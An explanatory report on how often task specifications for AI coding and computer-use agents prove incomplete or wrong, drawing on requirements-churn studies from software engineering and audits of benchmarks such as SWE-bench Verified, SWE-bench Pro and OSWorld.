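# How Often Task Specifications for AI Agents Turn Out Wrong, and What This Means for Oversight

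## What a task specification is and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It often works for a long stretch without further instructions. A task specification describes what the agent should do. People write most of it before they have seen any results, and it may prove incomplete or mistaken once the work is under way. How often this happens matters to anyone who supervises agents, because supervising them largely means comparing what they did with what someone asked for. Much of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and change software, because software work leaves a detailed record.

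A small case has all the parts: a person, an agent, a task and an overseer. The person uses Excalidraw, a drawing program that runs in the browser, and wants to build diagrams faster. The task is to add a menu that creates a new shape and joins it to an existing one with a connector. A coding agent does the work. The overseer is whoever or whatever decides if the work is acceptable: the same user trying out the menu, a colleague who approves the code, a suite of automated tests, or a second AI model that watches the agent. The agent delivers the menu, and the menu works. Then the user drags one of the shapes across the canvas and the connector stays on its old path. The user writes back that connectors must reroute when a shape moves. (The case comes from FeatureLoop, a set of test tasks that Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*.)

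The full specification is everything that people have told the agent, up to a given moment, about what to achieve and what to avoid. It includes the opening request, every later message and any standing instructions in the project's files. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds four of its 26 programming tasks around such a file. In these tasks, the user may say only that the file has changed, and the agent has to open it to learn how. Practitioners disagree about what the specification includes. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) quotes one who regarded the wording of an agent's prompt as "a requirements decision" and another who regarded it as "a technical/implementation tweak". Under the definition used here, the prompt is part of the specification, whoever edits it.

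A requirement is one checkable item of a specification, such as "connectors reroute when the user drags a shape". No list of requirements covers everything, and most gaps are harmless. The drawing request did not specify the thickness of the connector, but any sensible thickness would have been fine. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) calls such a detail underconstrained, meaning that any reasonable choice satisfies the person. A specification is underspecified only when it has several reasonable readings and the person would reject at least one of them. The same request may be underspecified in one setting and well specified in another, as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out. If every arrow in the drawing program had already moved with its shapes, the word "connector" would have been enough.

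### Telling a revision from an agent error

The user's message about rerouting could be any of several things, depending on what the user wanted earlier and what the request already contained.

A user's later request for connectors to reroute when shapes move is a clarification if it supplies a detail the user already wanted but had not stated, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to write down. It is an addition if it asks for something new while the earlier requirements stay in force. For example, the user may have thought only about creating shapes at first, and wanted rerouting after moving them. A reversal withdraws or contradicts an earlier requirement, or changes the goal. After using rerouting, the user might find that the lines jump around too much and ask for connectors to stay where they are. An agent error is a failure to do what the specification already said. If the user has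 asked for rerouting and the connector stays on its old path, a complaint about it does not change the specification.

When a user sends a new message about a result, the agent made an error if the text in force when it produced the result already ruled that result out. If the text did not rule it out, but the user would have rejected the result on the day they wrote the request, the message is a clarification. If the user would have accepted it that day, they have come to want something else, and the message is an addition if it leaves every earlier requirement standing or a reversal if it cancels one. A correction to a slip also counts as a reversal, because it contradicts the text, even though a user who typed "ellipse" and meant "rectangle" would have rejected the ellipse on the day.

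Whether a user's message revises the specification or reports an agent error depends more on when the user sends it than on its wording. For example, "The connector doesn't follow the shape" is a revision if sent on Monday, before anyone has mentioned rerouting, but an error report if sent on Wednesday, after the request for rerouting.

The question about the day of writing is the weak point, because the answer depends on what somebody had in mind at the time. The drawing example is hard to classify because it falls very near the border between clarification and addition. Feng and colleagues labelled all 147 groups of requirements that come after the opening requests in their tasks, and marked only the label for rerouting as low-confidence. They judged that the earlier requests weakly suggested the need for it, but that the exact behaviour was new information.

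Published labels cut across these categories, so a figure for "corrections" is seldom a figure for revisions. Three schemes show the difficulty:

- Shen and colleagues sort changes into extensions, corrections and conflicts. An extension adds a capability and leaves existing behaviour alone, which makes it an addition. A conflict overturns a core assumption, which makes it a reversal. A correction adjusts established behaviour without overturning a core assumption, and may be a clarification or a small reversal.
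- *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) deals with pushback, meaning a user's reaction against the agent's work or claims, whether from its last turn or from an earlier one. It has a separate label for users who change the approach or the work itself because of what the agent did. Its label "corrected", however, covers both an agent that departed from the request and an agent that misunderstood it, and a misunderstanding may be the fault of the request.
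- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, draw the line well for whole sessions: some users correct how the agent pursues a stable goal, others revise what the goal is. For single messages they use a broader label, also called "correction", which takes in both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests". One is an agent error and the other a reversal.

Even the clear distinction between how to do a task and what to do leaves some cases uncertain. Two *SWE-chat* researchers independently sorted 90 sessions by type of user and agreed on 71.

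This distinction matters for oversight because a legitimate revision looks like a fault under fixed-goal oversight, meaning any approval, monitoring, reward or proof that judges the agent against a goal set once at the start. If an automated test checks that connectors reroute and the user later reverses that requirement, the test will fail an agent that follows the user's latest message and pass one that ignores it. For this reason, Shen and colleagues had reviewers search their own tests for checks on superseded requirements.

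### Where the error comes from

A task specification can be wrong because its writer left out something they knew, because they could not have known something until they saw a result, or because the world or their wishes changed afterwards. These causes call for different precautions, and counting revisions is not enough to distinguish them.

People often leave out information even when their only job is to pass it on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators, asked to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface, conveyed the entire instruction only 34% of the time. The annotators were relaying prepared text. People describing their own wishes know them better but also take more for granted, so the figure may not apply to them.

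Many such omissions go unnoticed because the agent guesses right. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) took 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some out of the prompt and checked the output for all of them. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance on these was more likely to degrade when the model was updated. Putting all the requirements into one prompt would avoid the omissions, but it lowered performance with the models of the time.

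A specification can also be incomplete because the person has not yet decided what they want. Ram and colleagues separate underexpressed intent, where the person has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it, from indeterminate intent, where no answer exists until the person sees alternatives. The two can look the same because the request omits the point in both cases, but asking people what they want helps only if they already have an answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft's neutral tone and requests something more unusual. When asked what tone they want, they cannot answer. Only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant do they realize that they want a restrained but still revealing tone.

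The same thing happens in technical work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on mathematicians' use of AI for discovery, argues that users typically cannot fully describe their objective before they begin and rely on experiments to define it. The practitioners in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* found that evaluating an agent produced new requirements as well as a pass or fail result. On a smaller scale, our user tested the menu by dragging a shape and discovered a requirement.

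Researchers disagree about what happens in such cases, and the disagreement affects the sorting test. Kim and colleagues model the person as having latent wishes, arranged from general to specific. When the agent's reply names or shows a refinement that fits, the person recognises it and can state it from then on. On this view, the person already had the wish in some form, so a late message is close to a clarification. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) proposes that what the person wants may instead form during the exchange, so two people who begin alike could end up wanting different things because they saw different proposals. If so, the question of what the person would have rejected on the first day may have no answer. It is then safer to record the late message as an addition, because calling it a clarification assumes a wish the person may never have had.

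A complete and well-considered request can still go out of date. *SWE-Shift* (2026) sorts the changes that can happen while a coding agent is working into 12 families, including new code from collaborators, altered interfaces and expired sessions. Not all of these change the specification. If a colleague rewrites the code that draws arrows, the user still wants the same menu, and the agent must fit its work around the new code. But if the program now has to save drawings in a different format, a requirement has changed.

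People's wishes also change with no outside cause, but there is less research on this. The model in *DiscoverLLM* only lets a person's wishes accumulate, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores people who abandon a wish or backtrack. Most systems also don't record how firmly the person meant a request. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the overwhelming majority treated a passing preference and a settled intention alike. Dropping an idea that one was only trying out is a smaller change than overturning a decision, but without such a record both look like reversals.

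### Choosing what to count

The error rate for specifications depends on what one divides by. Suppose a project lasts two months and its opening request contains 20 requirements. The work takes 10 turns, each made up of one user message and the agent's work in response. The turns form two sessions, or connected series of turns. The user makes two revisions, both in the second session. One supplies the missing detail about rerouting to a requirement already on the list, and the other withdraws a requirement about the colour of new shapes.

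| Unit | What the two revisions amount to | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2 of 20 requirements change | 10% |
| Turn | 2 of 10 turns contain a revision | 20% |
| Session | 1 of 2 sessions contains a revision | 50% |
| Task | 1 of 1 task has a revision | 100% |
| Month | 2 of 20 requirements change in two months | 5% a month |

All five figures are correct. The monthly figure is what software engineers call requirements churn, the rate at which agreed requirements are added, changed or deleted.

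Smaller decisions about how to count also change the rates. The opening message cannot revise anything, so excluding it makes the rate by turn two in nine, or 22%. If the analyst treats rerouting as a twenty-first requirement, only one of the original 20 has changed, and the rate by requirement drops to 5%. The rate by session also depends on when the revisions happen, and would be 100% if the two had fallen in different sessions.

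The requirement is the hardest unit to define because one can nearly always split it. In the FeatureLoop task, rerouting means that the connector bends or curves, that it follows both shapes even when their relative direction changes, and that hand-drawn arrows stay as they were. These could count as one requirement or three. *Take It From Here* (2026) offers a workable rule with its "requirement atoms", which are complete requirements that can evolve independently of one another. If the user could sensibly change their mind about hand-drawn arrows and keep the rest, the requirement about those arrows should be listed separately.

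Some studies count events instead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) counts episodes of misalignment, which it defines as breakdowns that developer pushback makes visible. This method suits records of real use, where nobody has listed the requirements. However, it misses every fault the developer overlooked, and it counts agent errors as well as faults in the request.

A rate per requirement can be roughly converted into a rate per task. If each of *n* requirements has the same chance *p* of changing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changes during the task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 requirements, that is 88% if each has a 10% chance of changing, and 18% if each has a 1% chance. The formula probably overstates the risk for the whole task, because a change to one requirement tends to lead to changes in related ones. Still, a long specification can have a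 substantial chance of changing even when the rate per requirement is low. An overseer who reviews every turn can plan with the rate per turn, but one who approves a specification at the start and checks the result at the end needs the rate per task, which is usually much higher.

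## Taking a first estimate from software projects

Software engineers have counted changes to requirements for decades, and anyone who needs a rate for an agent's tasks can start from their figures. Their measure is requirements churn, which most of their literature calls volatility. Nurmuliani (2007), in *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*, a doctoral thesis on one software company, gives the usual formula for a given period:

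churn (%) = 100 × (requirements added + deleted + modified) ÷ total requirements

A project with 200 requirements that adds three, deletes one and rewrites two in a month has a churn of 3% for that month.

In *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?*, Lane and Boehm (2007) define a requirements change as a change to the baseline, the set of requirements that the customer and developers have agreed on and will alter only through recorded changes. Agile projects, which build software in short rounds, may have no baseline, so for these Lane and Boehm count changes to what the system can do. The figure excludes changes made before the baseline is agreed. Nurmuliani regards such early changes as constructive, because people are still exploring what the system should be, and changes after sign-off as potentially harmful.

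Churn counts edits to a document, which don't always match changes in what people want. An added requirement may be new, or it may clarify an existing one. A deleted requirement may be something people no longer want, or it may have duplicated another requirement. A modification may not change the meaning at all. In one of Nurmuliani's examples, the team inserted the words "instances of" to make a sentence clearer. Churn also misses cases where people stop wanting something but nobody edits the document.

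### Where the familiar figures come from

The most often repeated figure is 1% a month. It comes from Capers Jones, an American specialist in software measurement, and LoadStorm, a vendor of testing tools, traces it to his 1994 book *Assessment and Control of Software Risks*. His *Preventing Software Failure*, from 2011 or later, gives the same average. He adds that more than 10% of what a 12-month project delivers is missing from the original requirements, and almost a third for a 36-month project.

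Jones's 1% behaves as a rate of growth. A project that grows by 1% a month is 12.7% larger after 12 months and 43% larger after 36. The additions then make up 11% and 30% of the finished product, which matches the two shares Jones describes. Practical Software and Systems Measurement (2010), a set of slides on measuring projects, has a separate name for growth, "requirements creep", so a project could rewrite half its requirements and have no creep.

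The evidence for the average is thin because the project data of Jones's firm are proprietary, so outsiders cannot recompute it. His more dramatic cases come partly from legal disputes, and disputed projects are hardly typical. One project in a Canadian lawsuit doubled in size, and another, in a 2011 arbitration, grew from 15,000 to more than 20,000 function points, a unit of software size based on what a program does for its users. According to Jones (2000), clients in such disputes complain of late or faulty software, and vendors reply that the clients expanded the work. His largest example is a three-year project that exceeded its initial requirements by 289%, which is growth of nearly 4% a month.

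Xia (2003), a university seminar paper, gives a range of 1% to more than 3% a month, and PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) gives less than 1% to more than 4%. Their wording is so close to Jones's that the three estimates are probably related rather than independent measurements.

Another common figure, 0.5% to 1% a month, is a warning level rather than an average. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) credits it to Edward Yourdon in 2000 and Ralph Young in 2001, who reported that projects ran late or over budget whenever changes exceeded that rate. It does not describe the projects behind the claim. If this figure and Jones's average are both right, the typical project is already at or over the limit. The changes also may not cause the overruns, since a team that does not understand its subject will probably both change its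 requirements and miss its deadlines.

Davis and colleagues report that, on average, between 20% and 53% of original requirements change before a project is completed. The lower figure comes from a 1996 article by Jones and the upper one from a 1995 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Jones's 20% may restate his monthly rate, because growth of 1% a month reaches 20% in about a year and a half. Lane and Boehm cite a survey of 232 projects, which Susan Ferreira and colleagues used to build a simulation model. More than 78% of respondents had experienced some requirements volatility, which increased the size of the software by 32% on average. The survey is better evidence than a rule of thumb, though it relies on respondents' own reports.

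### What a monthly rate adds up to

Monthly growth in requirements compounds, because each month's additions become part of the total that grows the next month. At a monthly rate *r*, growth after 24 months is (1 + *r*)²⁴ − 1, or about 27% at 1% a month and about 61% at 2%. Multiplying the monthly rate by 24 would give 24% and 48%.

This formula is right only if every change adds a new requirement. If every change instead affects an existing requirement, and each requirement is equally likely to change in any month, the share that has changed at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁴.

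| Monthly rate | Growth after 24 months, if every change is an addition | Original requirements changed after 24 months, if no change is an addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 11% |
| 1% | 27% | 21% |
| 2% | 61% | 38% |
| 4% | 156% | 62% |

An overseer needs to know whether requirements are being added or existing ones are being changed. Additions create more work to check, but existing checks remain valid. When existing requirements change, some of those checks become wrong. Real projects have both kinds of change, and a single rate does not separate them.

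### What an average hides

Nurmuliani's case study, unlike the averages, includes a dated record of individual changes. The company, which the study calls by the pseudonym Global Development Systems, made large software products for other developers. Staff had to file a change request to alter an agreed document. Nurmuliani reviewed the requests for two successive releases and questioned the people involved. Most of the changes were to low-level requirements, the detailed items the team had produced by breaking down its broader aims.

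| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Change requests about requirements | 42 | 29 |
| Low-level requirements added | 58 | 48 |
| Low-level requirements deleted (in B, some only deferred) | 24 | 44 |
| Low-level requirements modified | 30 | 29 |
| Peak | May 2002, at the end of requirements analysis | October 2003, at the end of design |
| Most common reasons | Enhanced functions, product strategy, design improvement | Clearer wording, missing requirements, reduced scope, product strategy |

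In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell report that monthly churn in release A was 6.9% in April 2002, rose to 16.85% in May while the team was finishing its reviews of the specification, and was below 1% by October. They put the overall rate at 6% and call it tolerable, although it is six times Jones's average. Much of the gap probably comes from how changes were counted. The 6% includes every deletion and rewording of a low-level requirement, while the release gained only 34 such requirements on balance.

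Changes to Release B were spread more unevenly. Its 121 low-level changes between May 2003 and June 2004 averaged about nine a month, but 46 came in October alone: 24 deletions, 20 modifications and two additions. Many of the deletions followed discussions in which management and the marketing group realised that the release could not deliver some of its functions. An overseer who had planned for nine changes a month would have faced five times as many that month, nearly all of them to requirements that the team had already agreed on.

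Changes also cluster within requests. Counting high-level requirements too, the 42 requests in release A altered 118 requirements, nearly three each, and the 29 in release B altered 147, about five each. Counting requests therefore gives fewer changes than counting requirements. Some of these changes depended on one another. In release A, for example, the team deleted a requirement to support one operating system because another company's software did not run on it, and then had to add a requirement for an alternative. The assumption that requirements change independently, which simplifies the arithmetic, does not hold here.

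The timing of changes matters as well as their number. Lane and Boehm judge that steady change throughout a stage of work probably stops all progress on projects with higher rates of change. They think a single realignment mid-stage, or a few controlled bursts of change, may stop progress but not for long, and that deferring changes to the next stage probably does not stop it. *R015*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, accepts less volatility as a project advances, with limits of 40% at the critical design review, 20% when integration begins and 10% when the software is ready for testing. These limits suit a project whose changes come early, as in release A, but release B was still gaining requirements during its final tests.

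### Whether churn is a defect

NASA treats high volatility as a sign that people have not understood, defined or controlled their requirements, and recommends measures to reduce it. Most of the older literature takes a similar view. Davis and colleagues collect several statements of this view, including one from the paper on release A, which two of them co-wrote. They then argue against the view.

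Davis and colleagues base their argument on the difference between a requirement, which is written in a document, and a need, which is what users or customers actually want from the system. Refusing to change the requirements doesn't stop the needs from changing. The cost of development rises with the number and complexity of the requirements and of the changes to them, but the cost of satisfying the customer also rises with the mismatch between requirements and needs. They conclude that requirements should change in proportion to needs. Changing them more than this is capricious, while a team that changes them less may finish on time with a product nobody wants.

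The argument is conceptual. Its graphs have no scales, and nobody can observe the rate at which needs change, so a manager cannot use it to judge whether 3% a month is too much. But it does undermine the idea that a low rate is good news. A requirement can be stable and still wrong, as in PPI's example of the year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits risked failing when the century ended. The two-digit year was a user requirement, not a coding error, and clients and managers ignored or rejected the warnings of many engineers.

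*Obsolete Software Requirements*, by Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda, examines requirements that stay in the documents after needs have changed. It defines an obsolete requirement as one that a current or future release no longer needs and that has little or no value for customers or users. In a 2011 survey of 219 practitioners in 45 countries, 84.3% called such requirements a serious or "somehow serious" problem, and 73.6% said their process for handling requirements did not take obsolete ones into account. Respondents thought incorrect, inconsistent and ambiguous requirements were the most likely to become obsolete, and those based on laws or standards the least likely. They also expected obsolete requirements to cause more trouble in larger projects. Because the survey collected volunteers' opinions and did not count obsolete requirements in any project, it cannot supply a rate, but it gives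 reason to suspect that recorded churn misses many reversals.

Madampe, Hoda and Grundy (2020) interviewed 10 agile practitioners and surveyed 40 others for *A Multi-dimensional Study of Requirements Changes in Agile Software Development Projects*. Many were reluctant to accept changes, although agile methods are supposed to welcome them, as Davis and colleagues do. Some said they tried to prevent changes by defining requirements clearly in advance, and one product owner complained that changes in the middle of a round of work broke the team's concentration. When asked what share of all work items were requirements changes, 22 of the 40 survey respondents said less than a quarter, 10 said between a quarter and a half, and eight said more than half. These are estimates from a small sample, more than half of it in Sri Lanka. They also include some corrections of coding errors, because the survey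 listed bug fixes as a type of requirements change and 29 respondents said they received them.

The recorded reasons mostly suggest that people learn what they want as they go. In release B, missing requirements turned up in almost every phase, often when colleagues reviewed the design. The project manager explained that the team was working with a new Microsoft platform and that "no one knew in the beginning that we would need these requirements". Jones (1996), in *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, says the root cause is that many applications automate activities that people only partly understand, and does not mostly blame fickle clients.

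Some churn is still avoidable. One of the main reasons for change in release B was to make the wording clearer, and better drafting might have prevented some of those changes. How a team handles change also seems to matter. In *Software Project Management Practices*, Jones compared about 250 large projects from 1995 to 2004 and found that poor change control was one of six problems common to those that ran late, went over budget or were cancelled. A project can have poor change control even if its rate of change is low.

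### Whether late changes cost a hundred times more

The usual practical argument for suppressing change is that late changes are extremely expensive. NASA says a change after the design phase or during testing costs 10 to 100 times as much as the same change at the start. It attributes this to "studies" but lists no references. LoadStorm gives cost multiples for errors in requirements that rise to 10,000% by the time the software is in use, and credits project studies by IBM, GTE, TRW and other large corporations.

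According to Lane and Boehm, a fairly local change can take more than 100 times the normal effort when the team has to rerun comprehensive tests to verify it. Others tend to leave out this condition when they repeat the claim. Most of the effort in such a case goes into retesting, so the multiple would be much smaller for a team that can rerun its tests easily.

In the broadest test of the general claim, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) examined 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. If the claim held everywhere, effort would have risen steeply with the number of phases between an issue's introduction and its removal. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of older projects and may now occur only in some kinds of work.

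The study does not show that late changes are harmless. Its teams all followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method in which developers log their time, and less orderly teams may do worse. The study also looked at repairing defects, and a defect may simply be a failure to build what the specification already required. A new or reversed requirement can do a different kind of harm by making correct work useless.

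Nurmuliani's data come closer to that case. In both releases, changes in later phases tended to take more effort, especially additions. In release A, May 2002 had the most changes, but they took less effort in total than those of July and August. In release B, requirements that arrived during testing affected several components and their documentation. However, the data cover only two releases from one company, the hours are estimates from the change requests, and late additions may have taken more effort simply because they were larger. The data support expecting late additions to take more effort, but not 10 or 100 times more. An overseer who assumes such a multiple will resist legitimate revisions too strongly.

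### From months to hours

An agent may finish in an afternoon work that would once have taken weeks, but the causes of change are still there. Nurmuliani and colleagues trace the changes in release A to market demand, the developers' growing understanding of the product, and decisions by the organisation. Aaramaa, Dasanayake and colleagues (2017), in *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design*, report similar causes from interviews with 15 people who designed software architecture at one company. The interviews date from 2014, before anyone used AI agents for such work. Interviewees mentioned changing customer needs, priorities that shifted with each update of the list of planned work, and uncertainty about the requirements.

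Some of these causes depend on how much time passes. Markets, laws and company strategies seldom change during an afternoon, so they rarely affect a short task. But people discover missing requirements by examining a design or trying out a result, which they can do as soon as it exists. The user of the drawing program would have discovered the need for rerouting whether the agent had taken three minutes or three weeks to build the menu.

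Converting the monthly rate into hours is therefore misleading. If 1% of requirements change in a month of 160 working hours, a given requirement has a 0.05% chance of changing during an eight-hour task. For a task with 20 requirements, the chance of at least one change is about 1%. If we instead use the project-level figure, a 20% chance that each requirement changes before completion, the chance of at least one change rises to 99%. The second estimate is probably too high for a small task in a familiar program, but the first leaves out nearly everything people learn by looking at the work.

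The baseline is another difference between software projects and agents. In Nurmuliani's company, several groups reviewed the requirements before and after agreeing on them as a baseline, and the formal count left out whatever they had settled beforehand. An agent's opening request may be one person's first attempt, with no review. Much of the exploration that a software project finishes before its baseline then happens after the agent has started, and counts as revision. A rate per review or per delivered result suits an agent better than a rate per month, and a change is most likely when someone first tries the result.

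## Auditing a written task before an agent runs it

Requirements churn counts changes recorded after a project has begun, but auditors can also look for faults in a request before anyone acts on it. Benchmarks for AI agents, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, have given auditors thousands of requests to examine. Each task pairs a written request, which the agent sees, with acceptance tests, which it does not see. The request and the tests should cover the same requirements. If the tests require something that the request neither states nor implies, an agent can carry out the whole request and still fail. Either the request left out a requirement or the tests include one that nobody needed, and in both cases the task was faulty before any agent started on it. If no test checks something in the request, unfinished work can pass.

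People who give their own tasks to an agent also have hidden tests, because they will judge the result by standards they have only partly written down. For example, the user who wanted connectors to reroute had a hidden test.

Much of the auditing concerns SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023. It uses issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the pull request that resolved it, meaning the code changes that a developer proposed and the project accepted. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests that came with the pull request and older tests that check whether anything else has broken.

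OpenAI's announcement *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees. Making the setting work would be a reasonable response to the report, but it would fail the test.

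### How OpenAI filtered SWE-bench

OpenAI suspected that tasks like this one made its models look less capable than they were, so it organised a review by 93 software developers. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test each candidate reviewer. Three reviewers then separately examined each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each reviewer gave one score from 0 to 3 for whether the description was too vague to be a fair test, and another for whether the tests for the new behaviour would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores on each question, so a 2 or 3 from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. The reviewers also estimated how long the work would take and could report any other major problem.

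Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the filtered one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from removing harder tasks.

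Of all the tasks, 38.3% had vague descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests, but only 68.3% were removed, so at least 31.1% must have had both faults. That means at least about four in five tasks with vague descriptions also had unfair tests. But at least 22.8% of all tasks had unfair tests and a description that all three reviewers accepted. Someone who read only the descriptions would have approved those tasks, because the mismatch shows only when the description and the tests are read together.

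Flagging a task when just one reviewer objects raises these figures considerably. If the three reviewers objected independently, each would need only a 15% chance of objecting to produce the 38% for vague descriptions, and a 27% chance to produce the 61% for unfair tests. Real reviewers tend to object to the same tasks, so the average reviewer probably flagged more than 15% of descriptions, but fewer than 38%. OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict.

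Some labels are wrong in the other direction. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which cleaned data of this kind, found tasks that reviewers had rated as clear although the key information was behind an external link. Reviewers had also rated some tests as adequate although they required an exact error message that the description never gave.

### What the filter missed

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks in the filtered set that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although three earlier reviewers had approved each one.

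| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require an implementation detail that the request does not state | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check additional functions that the request does not mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In a task of the first kind, from the code-checking program pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the request, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. In a task of the second kind, from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the request describes only one.

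The 59.4% is the error rate among the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not across the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3, a capable model, kept failing them, and impossible requirements are one reason for failing. The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least 16% are faulty. If a share *f* of the 362 tasks that nobody re-examined also have faults, the total is (82 + 362*f*) ÷ 500. That gives 24% if *f* is 10%, and it reaches 59% only if the tasks o3 could solve are as faulty as the ones it could not.

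For tests that are too strict, *f* is probably low, because o3 was unlikely to keep passing tests that reject correct work. It is not zero, because a model may have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the request did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. An overseer who tests a request by trying it on an agent has the same problem. The agent may succeed because the request was clear or because it already had information the request left out.

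Because OpenAI looked only at failures, its sample underrepresents tests that are too lenient, which produce passes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests and applied them to the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. The same paper cites an automated checker that found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 13.6% of the 500 tasks. This is close to OpenAI's 16%, although the two methods may not have found the same tasks.

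*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of data-engineering tasks, is similarly limited because it covers only the tasks that one agent failed. Another agent might have failed other tasks and exposed different faults.

### The same audit on a newer benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It then audited SWE-bench Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks, along with their tests and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each task and classed 249 as broken,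 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The faults were of four main kinds: tests that were too strict, requests that omitted something the tests required, tests that checked too little, and requests that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the request specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the request would fail.

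The percentages for Pro are already out of all 731 tasks, so they don't need a correction like the one for the 59.4%. They still don't count any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

An independent auditor instead reviewed a random sample of 100 Pro tasks, partly with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and published the results the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. The auditor reported that the most common problem was lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the tests preserve a bug by expecting "is not one of" to give the same answer as "is one of", so a correct solution would fail. OpenAI's reviewers also found tests that checked too little, but less often. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Part of the difference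 may come from how each audit chose its tasks, since an audit that starts from signs of trouble is more likely to miss lenient tests.

Each request in Pro includes a list of requirements meant to prevent vagueness. The independent auditor found that these lists often went far beyond what the tests checked. Adding detail to a vague request can therefore create a different mismatch, in which the request contains many requirements that no test verifies.

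Other counts for the same 731 tasks are lower. SWE-bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, started from 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. The 102 revised tasks are 14% of the benchmark, but this count includes only reported faults. The counts range from 14% to 34% because the methods differ.

One explanation for these rates is the source of the tasks. OpenAI points out that people wrote the issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long exchanges, and never intended them as complete instructions. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because requests written specially for agents can be underspecified too. *TestJack* (2026) examines DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the requests from scratch and reviewed them, and classes 29 of its 113 requests (25.7%)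 as underspecified.

That figure comes from a different test. The TestJack auditors looked for behaviour that the reference solution has but most of the agents' accepted solutions lack, then checked whether the request mentions it. One request had two readings, but the official tests covered only a situation in which both gave the same result. Nobody asked the authors whether they would have rejected the agents' reading. The 25.7% therefore covers requests that authors and agents understood differently, and some of those differences may be harmless.

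### Requests outside coding

Ordinary computer tasks have similar faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed all 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, and found serious errors in about 10%. One task is to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the automatic check also requires a time of noon on both dates. Another is to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10% zoom.

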